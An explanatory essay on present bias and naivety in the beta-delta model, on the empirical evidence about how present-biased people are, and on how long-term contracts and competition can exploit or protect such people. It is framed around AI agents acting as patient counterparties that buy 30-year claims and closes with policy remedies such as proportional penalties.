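# Protecting present-biased people in long-term contracts with patient AI agents

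## What is present bias, and who would the patient AI counterparty be?

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now over everything that comes later. People who have it make plans for the future and reverse them when the moment arrives. For example, they intend to start saving next month, then put it off for another month when the time comes. Economists use the idea to explain low savings, expensive borrowing and postponed work. It matters for contracts because a contract can pay one side immediately and the other much later. A counterparty (the other side of a deal) that can wait may be able to buy claims on a person's future income, property or choices cheaply, with the person's agreement at every step. Lenders and investors have long been in that position, and so could AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks such as selling, lending or investing with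 little supervision.

In one such offer, a buyer pays a person 100 in cash today for a claim to 1,000, payable in 30 years. The money might come out of a pension, the eventual sale of a house or the person's later earnings. If the payment is certain and money keeps its value in the meantime, the person is giving up a yearly return of about 8 percent, which is less than many ordinary consumer loans charge. The person gains by selling if their discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down a later payment, is above 8 percent, and gains by refusing if it is below. Present bias complicates this, because a present-biased person gives a different answer today than they would have given if asked in advance.

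### The beta-delta model

The standard model needs only two numbers. Seen from today, a person values a stream of experiences as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the person's utility now, meaning how good the present period is for them, and u₁, u₂ and so on are their utilities in later periods. Delta (δ) is ordinary discounting, which applies once for every period of delay, so a yearly delta of 0.93 corresponds to a discount rate of roughly 7 percent. Beta (β) multiplies the utility of every future period by the same amount, however distant the period is. The person is present-biased if beta is below 1, and only ordinary discounting remains if it equals 1.

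Someone with a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1 has present bias but no ordinary impatience. If their utility equals the money they spend and they are offered 100 now or 130 in a year, they value the later sum at 0.7 × 130 = 91 and take the 100. If both dates are pushed back by a year, beta shrinks both sums, to 70 and 91, and they choose the 130. But if they can choose again when the year is up, the 100 is available immediately and the 130 is again worth 91 to them, so they switch to the 100, even though the sums and the one-year gap between them have not changed. Any later sum between 100 and about 143 (100 divided by 0.7) produces the same reversal.

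Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) remark in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* that a period in such models, the "now" in the formula, typically lasts no more than a day. The person in the example would therefore plan as patiently with a week's notice as with a year's.

Money is an imperfect illustration because discounting applies to when people enjoy or suffer something, which need not be when cash changes hands, as O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) warn in *Present Bias*. A person who can borrow at 10 percent should take the 130 however much they want to spend today, since they can borrow 100 now, repay 110 in a year and keep 20. The arithmetic above fits people who will spend the money when it arrives and cannot borrow cheaply against the later sum. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, gives a cleaner test that uses the pleasure itself. He asks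 whether you would like a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute one in an hour, then delays both options by a week. In the 30-year offer, the seller's access to other credit matters as much as their psychology, because someone who can borrow 100 at 5 percent has no reason to sell at 8.

### Impatience, present bias and naivety

Steady impatience, present bias and naivety about one's own present bias are easy to confuse, but they lead to different behaviour, and the 30-year offer affects people with each one differently.

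A steadily impatient person has a beta of 1 and a low delta. With a delta of 0.7 per year, they too value 130 in a year at 91 and take the 100. If both payments come a year later, they compare 70 with about 64 and still want the 100. They may end up poor, but their preference doesn't change as the payments get closer.

Over long periods, the two kinds of people value the same payment very differently. To the steadily impatient person, 1,000 in 30 years is worth about 0.02 today, because 0.7 applies 30 times over. To the present-biased person with a delta of 1, it is worth 700, because 0.7 applies only once, so this person would refuse an offer of 100 that the steadily impatient person would accept. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the same compounding to argue that noticeable short-run impatience is itself a sign of present bias. Someone who discounted steadily and cared 1 percent less about tomorrow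 than about today would give a day one year away less than 3 percent of today's weight, and nobody is that impatient.

Present bias contributes less to the 30-year sale than one might expect. Suppose a person has an ordinary discount rate of 7 percent. Without present bias, the claim is worth about 131 to them and they refuse 100. With a beta of 0.7, it is worth about 92 and they accept, although they would have refused if the buyer had asked them to commit a year ahead. This is the same reversal as in the 100-or-130 choice, with nearly the same numbers. But a beta of 0.7 only changes the decision for people whose ordinary discount rate is between about 6.7 and 8 percent. Someone with no ordinary impatience would need a beta below 0.1 to accept. In a single exchange of cash now for cash in 30 years, steady impatience and lack of other credit are therefore the main reasons people accept. Present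 bias matters only in marginal cases, unless the contract lets it affect more than one decision.

Two people with identical preferences can differ in how much present bias they expect to have in the future. A sophisticated person knows their own beta. A naive person underestimates their future present bias and, in the extreme case, expects none. Economists write the beta a person expects to have as β̂. Gottlieb and Zhang call a consumer partially naive when β̂ is greater than the true beta, up to and including 1.

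In the earlier choice between 100 in one year and 130 in two, a sophisticated person with a beta of 0.7 foresees that they will take the 100. Today the 130 is worth 91 to them and the 100 is worth 70, so they would pay up to 21 now to have someone remove the option of taking the 100. A fully naive person would pay nothing, since they are sure that they will wait.

Knowing about their own present bias can leave people worse off. Suppose a person may cash in a claim once, for 100 today, 130 next year or 169 the year after. The naive person values the 169 at 118 today, so they wait, but next year they give in and take the 130. The sophisticated person foresees that they would give in, values the 130 at only 91 today, and takes the 100. Both would have chosen the 169 if they had decided in advance, but the sophisticated person ends up with less. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin,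 1999) proves the general result. When the cost comes first, as with unpleasant work, sophistication always leaves a person better off than naivety. When the reward comes first, as it does when someone sells a distant claim for cash, sophistication can leave them worse off. Teaching people about their own bias may therefore do little for them unless they also get a way to commit themselves to waiting.

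### Where the model came from

The economist Robert Strotz showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) that people who choose the best spending plan as things look today, and are free to reconsider later, will generally not stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected. This is because the weight people put on a future pleasure depends on how far off it is. The champagne Strotz expects to drink on 26 September may come to matter more to him simply because the day is getting closer. Only a person who discounts all future dates at one constant rate will carry out the original plan. Strotz called a person who fails to notice the inconsistency a "spendthrift". A person who does notice can either bind their future self in advance or choose a more modest plan that they will follow.

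Meanwhile, psychologists were finding, first in animals and then in people, that discount rates are high over short delays and fall as the delay grows. In 1968 the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak wrote down the beta-delta formula to describe how one generation cares about the next. In 1997 Laibson used it in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* to describe conflict within one person. The golden eggs are assets such as pensions and homes, which yield a lot over the long run but lose value if the owner tries to cash them in at once. Laibson counted over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in American household assets in 1994 as illiquid in this sense. Consumers in the model foresee that their preferences will reverse, and they benefit from holding wealth they cannot quickly spend. Financial innovation can therefore harm them by making that wealth easier to reach. A buyer who offers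 cash today for money due in 30 years supplies this sort of liquidity.

People can also use long contracts to bind their future selves. Laibson quotes Strotz's list of people who do this, which includes savers in Christmas clubs and the worker whose creditors constantly seize part of his wages. Strotz saw nothing irrational in such a worker, which is a generous reading of chronic debt. The same facts would fit a naive borrower, so one cannot tell from the contract alone whether a person has bound themselves on purpose.

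O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) introduced the term "present-biased preferences" and compared naive and sophisticated people, where earlier work had mostly assumed one or the other. In their example, nearly everyone asked in February would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes, most people put it off. To decide which of a person's conflicting wishes should count, O'Donoghue and Rabin relied mainly on long-run preferences, meaning what the person would want when every option still lies in the future. This amounts to setting beta to 1. In 2015 they acknowledged that economists had not agreed on a single standard, though they expected this one to prevail. On the separate empirical question of whether people are present-biased, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*,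 pooled 220 estimates and found that on average they are, with wide variation between studies.

### Who would be on the other side?

The patient counterparty in these models has no psychology. Gottlieb and Zhang's firms, for instance, maximise expected profit and can save or borrow freely at the market interest rate. Such a firm has no present bias and a lower discount rate than most of its customers. A well-run bank or insurer already comes fairly close to this, so an AI would hardly be the first patient counterparty. An AI agent could take the firm's side of the contract in three ways, which differ in who ends up owning the claim.

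The most ordinary counterparty is an AI agent that sells or lends for a firm. It talks to the customer, proposes terms within the firm's limits, and closes the deal. The firm provides the 100, owns the right to the 1,000, and receives any complaints.

An agent could also manage a fund that buys long-term claims. It would look for people who expect money later and offer to buy their claims. The fund would own each claim, and its investors would eventually receive the 1,000. Unlike a lender, which may sell a loan within months, the fund's business would be to hold claims for decades.

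Neither arrangement needs new law, because companies and funds already own property and sign contracts. The AI agent does work for them that an employee or older software might have done.

The remaining possibility is an AI that owns property, pays the 100 from its own account and collects the 1,000 for itself. This is hypothetical, because no legal system now allows it. An AI would need legal personhood, which Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* defines as the recognised ability to bear rights and obligations, including the rights to own property, to sue and to open a bank account. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out that AI systems have no such rights under existing law, and some American laws now bar judges from granting them. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts,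 which they argue could be useful.

Argentina has come closest to letting an AI own property. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "non-human corporations", which AI agents or robots would run and which could hold assets and sign contracts with no human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports a further concession in August, when the government's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, said that a person or another legal entity would have to answer for every automated company. In late September the plan was still a bill,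 and experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) considered it unprecedented worldwide. Under the May draft the corporation, rather than the AI running it, would own the claim to the 1,000. But with no human investors waiting to be paid, such a corporation would in practice be close to an AI that owns property.

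## How present-biased are people, and do they know it?

Average estimates of beta range from about 0.66 to just under 1, depending on what researchers offer people and how quickly they deliver it. It is harder to establish whether people know about their own present bias, because researchers have to compare what people predict they will do with what they later do. Some of the best evidence comes from payday borrowers, who predict their own behavior rather well, but they have had practice that someone selling a 30-year claim lacks.

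### How researchers measure beta

Many recent estimates come from an experiment called the convex time budget, which the economists Andreoni and Sprenger introduced in 2012. A participant divides a sum of money between an earlier and a later date, and whatever they leave for the later date earns interest. If they take c₁ early and c₂ late out of a budget m, at an interest rate r for the whole gap, then

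c₁ + c₂/(1 + r) = m

The experimenter repeats the question many times with different dates and interest rates. Changing the gap between the dates shows ordinary discounting, and changing the interest rate shows how quickly extra money loses its appeal as a person gets more of it at once. To find beta, the experimenter keeps the gap and the rate fixed and moves both dates, so that the earlier date is today in one question and a few weeks away in another. Someone with a beta of 1 divides the money the same way both times, while a present-biased person takes more of it at the earlier date when that date is today.

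Take a person with a beta of 0.7 and no ordinary impatience, who gets the same added satisfaction from every doubling of their money. If both dates are in the future, they spend half the budget on each. If the earlier date is today, they spend 1/(1 + 0.7), or about 59 percent, of it today.

Either-or questions, such as whether someone would prefer 100 now or 130 in a year, cannot separate impatience from the diminishing value of extra money. A person who would get little out of the extra 30 may take the 100 without being impatient.

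Some experimenters measure present bias with work instead of money, because people feel the effort of work when they do it. Participants divide tedious tasks, such as copying out strings of characters, between two dates, and present-biased people leave more tasks for the later date.

### What the pooled estimates say

Imai and colleagues pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles, all of which used convex time budgets. The average beta is about 0.95. It is about 0.98 for money alone, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias, and about 0.88 for work.

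Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, collected 81 estimates from 62 papers, using any method of measurement. They found present bias, with an average beta of 0.82 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90) and 0.66 for other rewards such as food, effort and health (interval 0.51 to 0.85). The average for other rewards is based on only 13 estimates.

Both teams suspected that researchers are more likely to report a result when it shows present bias. Without such selective reporting, imprecise estimates of beta should scatter evenly around the average, but in both collections they tend to be low. Correcting for this raises the average beta for money in Cheung and colleagues' data to 0.87, which is still clearly below 1. Most of the corrections that Imai and colleagues tried leave beta close to 1 for money and between 0.90 and 0.93 for work, but one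 standard correction leaves no detectable present bias even for work.

The two teams' data agree more closely than their headline numbers do. When Cheung and colleagues look only at convex time budgets, they also get an average of 0.98. But the method may not cause the difference in headline numbers, since its effect fades once they account for who took part and how each study was run. University students show less bias than other adults, and people who sign up for a laboratory session and arrive on time probably have fewer self-control problems than most. The estimates also vary a lot. The median for money is 0.96, and 7 percent of the money estimates show the opposite of present bias, with people giving extra weight to the future.

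These numbers imply milder present bias than the beta of 0.7 in the earlier example of the 30-year claim. A person with an ordinary discount rate of 7 percent and a beta of 0.87 values the 1,000 at about 114 today, so they turn down the offer of 100. At that beta, present bias changes the decision only for people whose discount rate is between about 7.5 and 8 percent.

### When does "now" end?

Experiments with money may miss present bias because even the early payment arrives too late. Experimenters often pay the early and late sums in the same way, so that people don't choose the early one merely because they distrust the promise of a later payment or find it a nuisance to collect. Andreoni and Sprenger, for instance, put the early cheques in students' campus mailboxes by the end of the day, and found no present bias. But a student choosing in the morning may already think of a cheque that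 comes that afternoon as "later".

Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, tested for present bias in 494 adults from two of Nairobi's informal settlements. Each participant made 48 decisions about dividing 400 or 600 Kenyan shillings between an earlier and a later payment. The typical participant spent 146 shillings a day. The laboratory sent every payment through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money system, which it had used to pay all of them before. In one version, same-day payments reached people's phones around the time they left, and they could get cash at a shop across the street. In the other, same-day payments arrived by six in the evening, at least four hours after the session.

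People who could get the money immediately took 47.7 percent of the budget at the earlier date when that date was today, and 44.9 percent when it was two or four weeks later. This implies a beta between 0.902 and 0.924. Among people who had to wait until the evening, the shares were 43.6 and 42.9 percent, which indicates almost no present bias.

A shortage of cash does not seem to explain the result. People with little access to money showed no more bias than others, and nearly all those with substantial savings sometimes took part of the budget early even when the interest for waiting far exceeded market rates. The shift is only about three percentage points, and the evening version ran only in 2016, while the immediate version ran in both 2015 and 2016. But Imai and colleagues find across studies that beta is similarly lower where experimenters paid by the end of the session than where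 they only promised payment within the day.

Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that this gives firms considerable power over consumers, because a small change in timing costs a firm almost nothing. In the 30-year offer, a person might accept 100 if it reaches their phone in seconds but refuse it if it arrives tonight.

The most recent experiment on both money and work fits this account. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, had people transcribe strings of characters over three days, choose how much to do each day at various wages, and predict their own later choices. They estimate a beta between 0.70 and 0.79 for work, while their main estimate for money is 0.95, which they cannot distinguish from 1. However, they paid everyone on the evening of the third day, after the session ended, so given the Kenyan result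 we would expect little bias over the money.

Participants predicted that their own beta over work would be between 0.80 and 0.88, which suggests they were partly aware of their bias. But with only 80 people in the main analysis, the gap between predicted and actual bias is not statistically significant.

Records of people's everyday choices are a poor substitute for experiments like these. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that such data can be used to estimate the product of beta (present bias) and delta (steady impatience) quite precisely, but each one separately only roughly. This is a serious limitation for a 30-year claim, because steady impatience can make the claim almost worthless to its owner, while present bias alone does not.

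### Do payday borrowers see the next loan coming?

Researchers can test self-knowledge outside the laboratory by comparing people's plans with what they do. Kuchler and Pagel (2018), in *Sticking to Your Plan*, used spending and income data to classify people with credit card debt as sophisticated or naive. As expected, sophisticated people's plans for paying down their debt predicted their payments better than naive people's plans did.

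Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) estimated both beta and naivety among payday borrowers in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. It typically costs $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks, or 391 percent a year, and most borrowers soon take out another. Critics see these loans as a trap for people who wrongly expect to get out of debt.

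The experiment ran in 41 of one lender's stores in Indiana from January to March 2019. Customers who had just borrowed, or were about to, answered questions on a tablet, and 1,205 of them gave usable answers. They first estimated how likely they were to take out another payday loan, from any lender, in the next eight weeks. A statewide database then showed whether they did.

On average, borrowers predicted a 70 percent chance that they would borrow again. In the control group, which received no reward that could change its behaviour, 74 percent did. The errors came mainly from the least experienced quarter of borrowers, who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months and underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers predicted correctly on average.

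People may correctly predict their own behavior and still be unhappy with it. To test whether payday borrowers were, Allcott and colleagues offered them a $100 bonus for staying free of payday debt for eight weeks, and asked how much guaranteed money they would accept instead. Borrowers expected the bonus to cut their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent.

Those forecasts imply that the bonus should be worth about 40 dollars to someone who has no present bias and doesn't mind risk. They have a 30 percent chance of collecting 100 dollars for staying out of debt when they would have done so anyway, which adds 30 dollars to the bonus's value. They have a 50 percent chance of borrowing regardless and getting nothing. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, they give up a loan they would otherwise have taken. Doing without it costs them between 0 and 100 dollars, so they come out about 50 dollars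 ahead on average, which adds another 10 dollars.

Borrowers valued the incentive not to borrow at 52 dollars on average, 12 more than the predicted 40. Dislike of risk cannot explain the difference, because it would push the value below 40. These borrowers disliked risk, valuing a coin flip for 100 dollars at only 42. They were apparently willing to pay for a reason not to borrow. When asked directly, 54 percent said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10 percent said they would not like it at all.

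Allcott and colleagues estimate from these answers that beta averages between 0.74 and 0.83, depending on how strongly borrowers dislike risk. The beta that borrowers expect to have, β̂, is between 0.76 and 0.87. The ratio of beta to β̂ measures self-knowledge, with 1 meaning full sophistication. It averages between 0.95 and 0.98 overall, about 1.00 for experienced borrowers, and between 0.79 and 0.89 for the least experienced quarter.

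Before releasing the results, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 103 academics, regulators and others who knew about payday lending or behavioural economics. They told these experts that about 70 percent of borrowers would borrow again and asked what the borrowers themselves would predict. The average guess was 40 percent, so the experts expected borrowers to be off by 30 points, when they were actually off by 4.

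However, borrowers badly misjudged the bonus. They expected it to reduce their borrowing by 20 percentage points, but the actual reduction was about 4. Experienced borrowers predicted this no better than anyone else. Some people may have forgotten the offer, since they claimed only 44 percent of the 100-dollar gift cards, compared with 76 percent of the 10-dollar cards they got for taking part. Either way, knowing how they behave with ordinary payday loans did not help borrowers predict how they would behave under an unfamiliar arrangement.

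### Bans and limits on repeat borrowing

Allcott and colleagues then simulated how common regulations would affect borrowers and judged the outcomes by long-run preferences. The table shows the benefit borrowers get from payday loans, as a percentage of the benefit people with no present bias would get with a 500-dollar cap on loans. Each range covers two assumptions about how sensitive borrowers' demand is.

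| Rule | With the estimated bias | With the bias experts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Loans of up to 500 dollars | 89–96% | 47–81% |
| Loans of up to 400 dollars | 80–89% | 47–76% |
| 500-dollar limit, and borrowers must repay by the third period after borrowing | 93–97% | 88–96% |
| Ban that pushes borrowers to lenders charging 25% instead of 15% | 75–90% | 26–72% |

In this model, bans and tighter limits on loan size hurt borrowers, because people who roughly know what a loan will cost them mostly take loans worth having. A ban on all high-cost credit would remove the whole benefit in the first row. Limiting repeat borrowing helps, because it makes people repay sooner, as they had wanted to in advance. This limit would help far more if borrowers were as naive as the experts thought, but under that assumption the simulation produces much more repeat borrowing than actually occurs.

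These results depend on the model's assumptions that each need for a loan is a given, although better saving might have prevented some, and that borrowers know about any cheaper credit they could get. Still, the case for limiting repeat borrowing is stronger than the case for a ban, because the limit helps under both sets of estimates.

### A 30-year claim gives no practice

Payday loans fall due within weeks, so borrowers frequently find out whether they can do without another. Among borrowers in Indiana, each additional loan in the previous six months was associated with underestimating the chance of borrowing again by about 2.7 percentage points less. Learning is a natural explanation, but Allcott and colleagues compared different people at one point in time, so they cannot be sure that experience caused the difference.

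Someone who sells a 30-year claim will probably do it only once. They may not feel the cost until the buyer collects, when it is too late to apply the lesson to a similar decision. Such a seller is therefore more like the inexperienced borrowers, who were wrong by 20 points. Even a seller who has used payday loans for years might do no better, since experienced borrowers predicted their response to the bonus so poorly.

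Repeated borrowing does not reliably teach people either. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with around 4,500 customers of a pawn lender in Mexico City. The lender had made over 4 million loans to just over a million clients in three years, so many must have borrowed repeatedly. Yet customers put their chance of recovering the pawned item at 92 percent on average, while 44 percent of loans ended in default. A borrower who defaults loses gold worth more than the loan and any payments already made.

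Requiring three monthly payments, with a small fee for lateness, cut borrowers' costs by 19 percent and defaults by 17.5 percent. But when people could choose between this plan and the usual flexible loan, only 11 percent chose the plan, and those who declined it would have saved at least as much as the average borrower. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect overconfidence, though neither their measure of overconfidence nor that of present bias predicts who chose the plan. So the good self-knowledge of payday borrowers in Indiana is weak evidence about borrowers elsewhere, and even weaker evidence about people selling something for the first time.

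Misjudging one's own future behaviour does limited harm when a person sells the claim outright for cash, because the seller has no further choice to make. It matters more if the contract leaves a decision for later. Suppose the buyer offers the seller a right to buy the claim back next year, and the seller thinks they are 70 percent likely to use it when the true chance is 50 percent. The seller will overvalue that right and may accept less cash today.

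## How does a contract profit from present bias?

Firms profit from present bias mainly when people mispredict their own later choices, such as whether they will buy back a claim they have sold. A firm can make a new offer once the person's preferences have shifted, or it can write one contract that combines an attractive plan with an expensive way out of it. Competition protects people fairly well against repeated offers, but much less reliably against the single contract.

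### Two trades that leave a person with less

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example that lasts three days. A naive person has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after, or (3, 2, 1) for short. Their beta is 1/2, their delta is 1, and consuming c on any day gives them a utility of ln c, the natural logarithm of c. Today they value a plan at

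ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

Tomorrow they will value the last two days at ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, but today they expect to care about both days equally.

A trader with no competitors offers to swap (3, 2, 1) for (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). Both are worth about 1.445 to the person today, so they would accept if the trader added even a tiny amount. The trade looks prudent because it moves consumption from tomorrow to the last day. The trader keeps the difference of 0.17 units.

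The next day the person holds 1.46 for each remaining day and now wants more of it immediately. The trader offers 1.84 today and 0.92 tomorrow in exchange. Both options are worth about 0.564 to the person, who accepts again, and the trader keeps another 0.16. The person ends up with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less on every day than they started with. The trader takes about 0.33 of the original 6 units, or 5.6 percent.

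Economists call such a sequence of trades a Dutch book or a money pump. A firm might run one by selling a locked savings plan and later selling early access to the money. A sophisticated person would foresee the second trade, so the firm could not make them a profitable first offer.

Competition changes the result because rival traders undercut each other until they swap units one for one.

| | One trader | Competing traders |
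|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

The person still changes their mind, but they lose nothing by it. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves in general that, in a competitive equilibrium, nobody takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour.

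The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that the pleasure of consuming on one day doesn't depend on consumption on other days, which rules out habits. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative to this condition. The theorem also requires an equilibrium to exist, and Gabrieli and Ghosal show that with time-inconsistent preferences there may be none, even in a simple three-period economy.

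Free trading is the condition most likely to fail in practice. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible, but only for people with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour, who are the people who need protection. If each swap in the right-hand column carried a small fee, the person would end up where they started, having paid the fee twice.

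Even when the theorem holds, people can lose from trading. Suppose the person starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5). In a competitive market they again end up with (3, 2, 1), as Laibson shows. They still have 6 units, so this is not a Dutch book. But judged by their preferences on any of the three days, they would have been better off not trading. On the first day, for example, they valued the original plan at 1.466 and the final one at 1.445. They traded because they expected to end up with (3, 1.5, 1.5), which they valued at 1.504.

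### A plan that the person will not follow

A firm can get a similar result from a single contract that includes a choice. Gottlieb and Zhang illustrate this with a fully naive person who has a beta of 1/2, a delta of 1 and a total income of 1 to spread over three periods. The interest rate is zero, and the utility of consuming c is √c.

If the contract allowed no later choices, the person's favourite plan would be to consume 2/3 now and 1/6 in each later period. They value this plan at √(2/3) + ½(√(1/6) + √(1/6)), or about 1.22. A firm that offered it would break even.

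Now suppose another firm offers a flexible contract that pays 8/27 in the first period and then lets the person choose between two options.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without choices | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Flexible contract, option the person expects to take | 0.30 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Flexible contract, option the person takes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

When signing, the person thinks they will be patient in period 2. They expect to value the patient option at √(50/27), or 1.36, and the other at 0.84, so they are sure they will wait. On that assumption, the flexible contract is also worth 1.22 to them today, so a tiny improvement would persuade them to choose it.

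In period 2, the person's beta of 1/2 reduces the value they place on the large final payment. Waiting is now worth 0.68 to them and taking some money immediately is worth 0.69, so they take the money. The firm has collected an income of 1 and paid out 8/27, 8/27 and 7/81, which leaves a profit of 26/81, or about 0.32. If the person had waited, the firm would have paid out 2.15 and lost more than the person's entire income, so the firm can advertise this plan only because it knows that the person will abandon it.

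The person's long-run utility, which here is the sum of the three utilities, is 1.38 under the flexible contract and would have been 1.63 under the plan without choices.

### Why competition between lenders may not help

In that example, a rival could win the customer by giving back some of the 0.32. But *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) shows that borrowers can lose a lot even when competition has driven lenders' profits to zero.

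In their model, a person borrows an amount c and repays q in period 1 and r in period 2. Repaying x costs them k(x), which rises faster as x grows. When signing, they value the loan at c − k(q) − k(r). They weigh the benefit and both repayments equally because people often borrow for things they will enjoy later, such as a house. In period 1, however, they choose the repayment schedule that minimises k(q) + βk(r), which gives too little weight to the second repayment.

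Suppose beta is 1/2 and repaying x costs the borrower x²/2. A sophisticated person borrows 2 and repays 1 in each of two periods, for a net benefit of 2 − ½ − ½ = 1. Competing lenders offer a naive person a loan of 3, to be repaid in a single payment of about 1.73 in period 1. That payment would cost 1.5, so the borrower expects a net benefit of 1.5. But in period 1 they can also pay 1 and leave 2 for later. This feels no worse at that moment, because paying 1 now costs ½ and beta halves the later cost from 2 to 1, which again adds up to 1.5. They defer, and the two repayments cost them 2.5 in total, so their net benefit is only 0.5, half of what the sophisticated borrower gets.

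The lender lent 3 and got back 3, so it made no profit, even though putting off 0.73 of the first repayment made the borrower owe 2 in the second period. Competition makes lenders return the penalty income to borrowers as a bigger loan, which harms them further because they were already going to repay it badly. A lender without competitors would offer the same repayment options but lend less.

In this model, a slightly naive borrower gets the same contract and suffers the same loss as a completely naive one. Heidhues and Kőszegi emphasise that small errors in self-knowledge can therefore cause large losses. But the loss still depends on beta. With the costs used above, the net benefit falls by only 2 to 6 percent when beta is between 0.74 and 0.83, the range Allcott and colleagues estimated for payday borrowers.

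The model resembles some real contracts. Most American credit cards at the time charged no interest if the customer repaid everything within a month, but charged it on all purchases if even one dollar remained unpaid. Many subprime mortgages (home loans to riskier borrowers) started with low payments that soon rose sharply, which pushed people to refinance and pay a penalty for doing so. But Heidhues and Kőszegi admit that their theory does not convincingly explain why mortgages for safer borrowers rarely had these features.

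Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2004) studied firms that charge an initial fee and then a price for each use. If a product brings immediate pleasure and delayed costs, firms set the price per use above their cost of providing it. They also choose renewal fees so that naive customers wrongly predict whether they will renew. The later credit model builds on this work by letting lenders choose any repayment terms they like.

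### Banning large penalties for small delays

The borrower's loss in the credit model depends on an all-or-nothing choice, so Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest requiring lenders to let people defer a small amount for a proportionally small charge. A borrower who slightly overestimates their self-control will then defer slightly more than planned, and the loan will cost only a little more than they expected.

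Sophisticated borrowers lose nothing from this ban if lenders can recognise them. If lenders cannot, both kinds of borrower sign the same contract, and the penalties that naive borrowers pay subsidise the sophisticated ones. The ban shrinks this subsidy but still raises total welfare, as long as the naive borrowers are not too naive. All borrowers would prefer a market without the ban because they all believe they will repay on time, so a regulator cannot expect the people it protects to ask for the ban.

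The ban may not be enough for very naive borrowers, who can badly misjudge their own behaviour even at a single interest rate. Heidhues and Kőszegi also consider limiting how much repayment people can defer, or capping the rate.

American law moved in this direction at about the same time. In 2008 the Federal Reserve restricted prepayment penalties on high-interest mortgages, and the Credit CARD Act of 2009 required late fees and similar charges to be "reasonable and proportional" to the customer's lapse. An equivalent rule for a 30-year claim might let the seller buy back any fraction of it at a proportionate price, instead of having one chance to buy back all of it.

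### Does the loss vanish in long contracts?

The examples so far have only three periods. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that the welfare loss from present bias approaches zero as the number of periods grows, even for naive people. This is surprising because a longer contract gives the firm more chances to exploit them.

The firm repeats the same trick in every period. The person expects to consume nothing for a while in return for a huge payment at the end, but then gives in and takes an option that lets them consume now and postpones the sacrifice by one period. Their consumption is therefore smooth until the last period, when they cannot postpone the sacrifice any further.

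Beta drops out of all these choices except the last. In every period, the person compares consuming now with the final payment, and shrinks the final payment by the same beta each time. When the firm designs the contract, the betas cancel, and what the person ends up consuming is the plan that maximises

u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + … + δᵀ⁻²u(c_{T−1}) + βδᵀ⁻¹u(c_T)

where T is the number of periods. This is the person's long-run utility, except that the last period counts for too little.

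In the three-period example, competition between firms produces consumption of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Long-run utility is 1.67, which is 3.8 percent below the maximum of 1.73 from consuming 1/3 in each period. The shortfall would be 0.4 percent with 30 periods and 0.03 percent with 365.

Sophistication again leaves people worse off. A sophisticated person demands the plan without choices, consumes 2/3 immediately, and gets 1.63. Unlike the borrower in the credit model, they are already tempted when they sign, so they commit to a plan that gives them too much today. Their loss also persists in long contracts. Becoming only partly aware of one's bias makes no difference, because the firm offers the same contract to anyone who is at all naive.

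The theorem depends on the number of decisions, not the number of years, so it should not reassure someone selling a 30-year claim. A contract that manages someone's consumption every day for 30 years involves about 11,000 decisions, whereas an outright sale for cash involves one.

The promised final payment also becomes absurdly large. In the 30-period version of the example, with an income of 1 per period, the contract would have to promise more than 3,200 in the last period, over 100 times the person's total income. Few people would believe such an offer, and regulators should not rely on people believing it. The result also assumes that firms know each customer's beta, that contracts are exclusive, and that they cover consumption rather than work. If any of these assumptions fails, the loss remains however long the contract lasts.

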